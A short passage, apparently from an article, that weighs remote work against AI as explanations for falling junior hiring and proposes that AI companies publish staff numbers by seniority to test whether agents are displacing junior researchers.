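Remote work could explain the same fall. Many jobs that AI can help with are done on a computer, so people can also do them from home. New staff are harder to train remotely, which gives employers a reason to prefer experienced people whether or not they use AI. To separate the two explanations, economists would need to compare jobs that are equally exposed to AI but differ in how many people work from home.

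Neither explanation is specific to AI researchers, who are a tiny share of young workers and whose field has been growing fast. Their prospects could be better than those of other young programmers because companies are spending so much on AI, or worse because AI companies adopt agents first. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish staff numbers by seniority, separating researchers from engineers. If the number of junior researchers fell while senior hiring and research spending kept rising, agents would be a likely cause. Growth in both groups would suggest that agents are not yet keeping people out of junior jobs, the usual way into the field.
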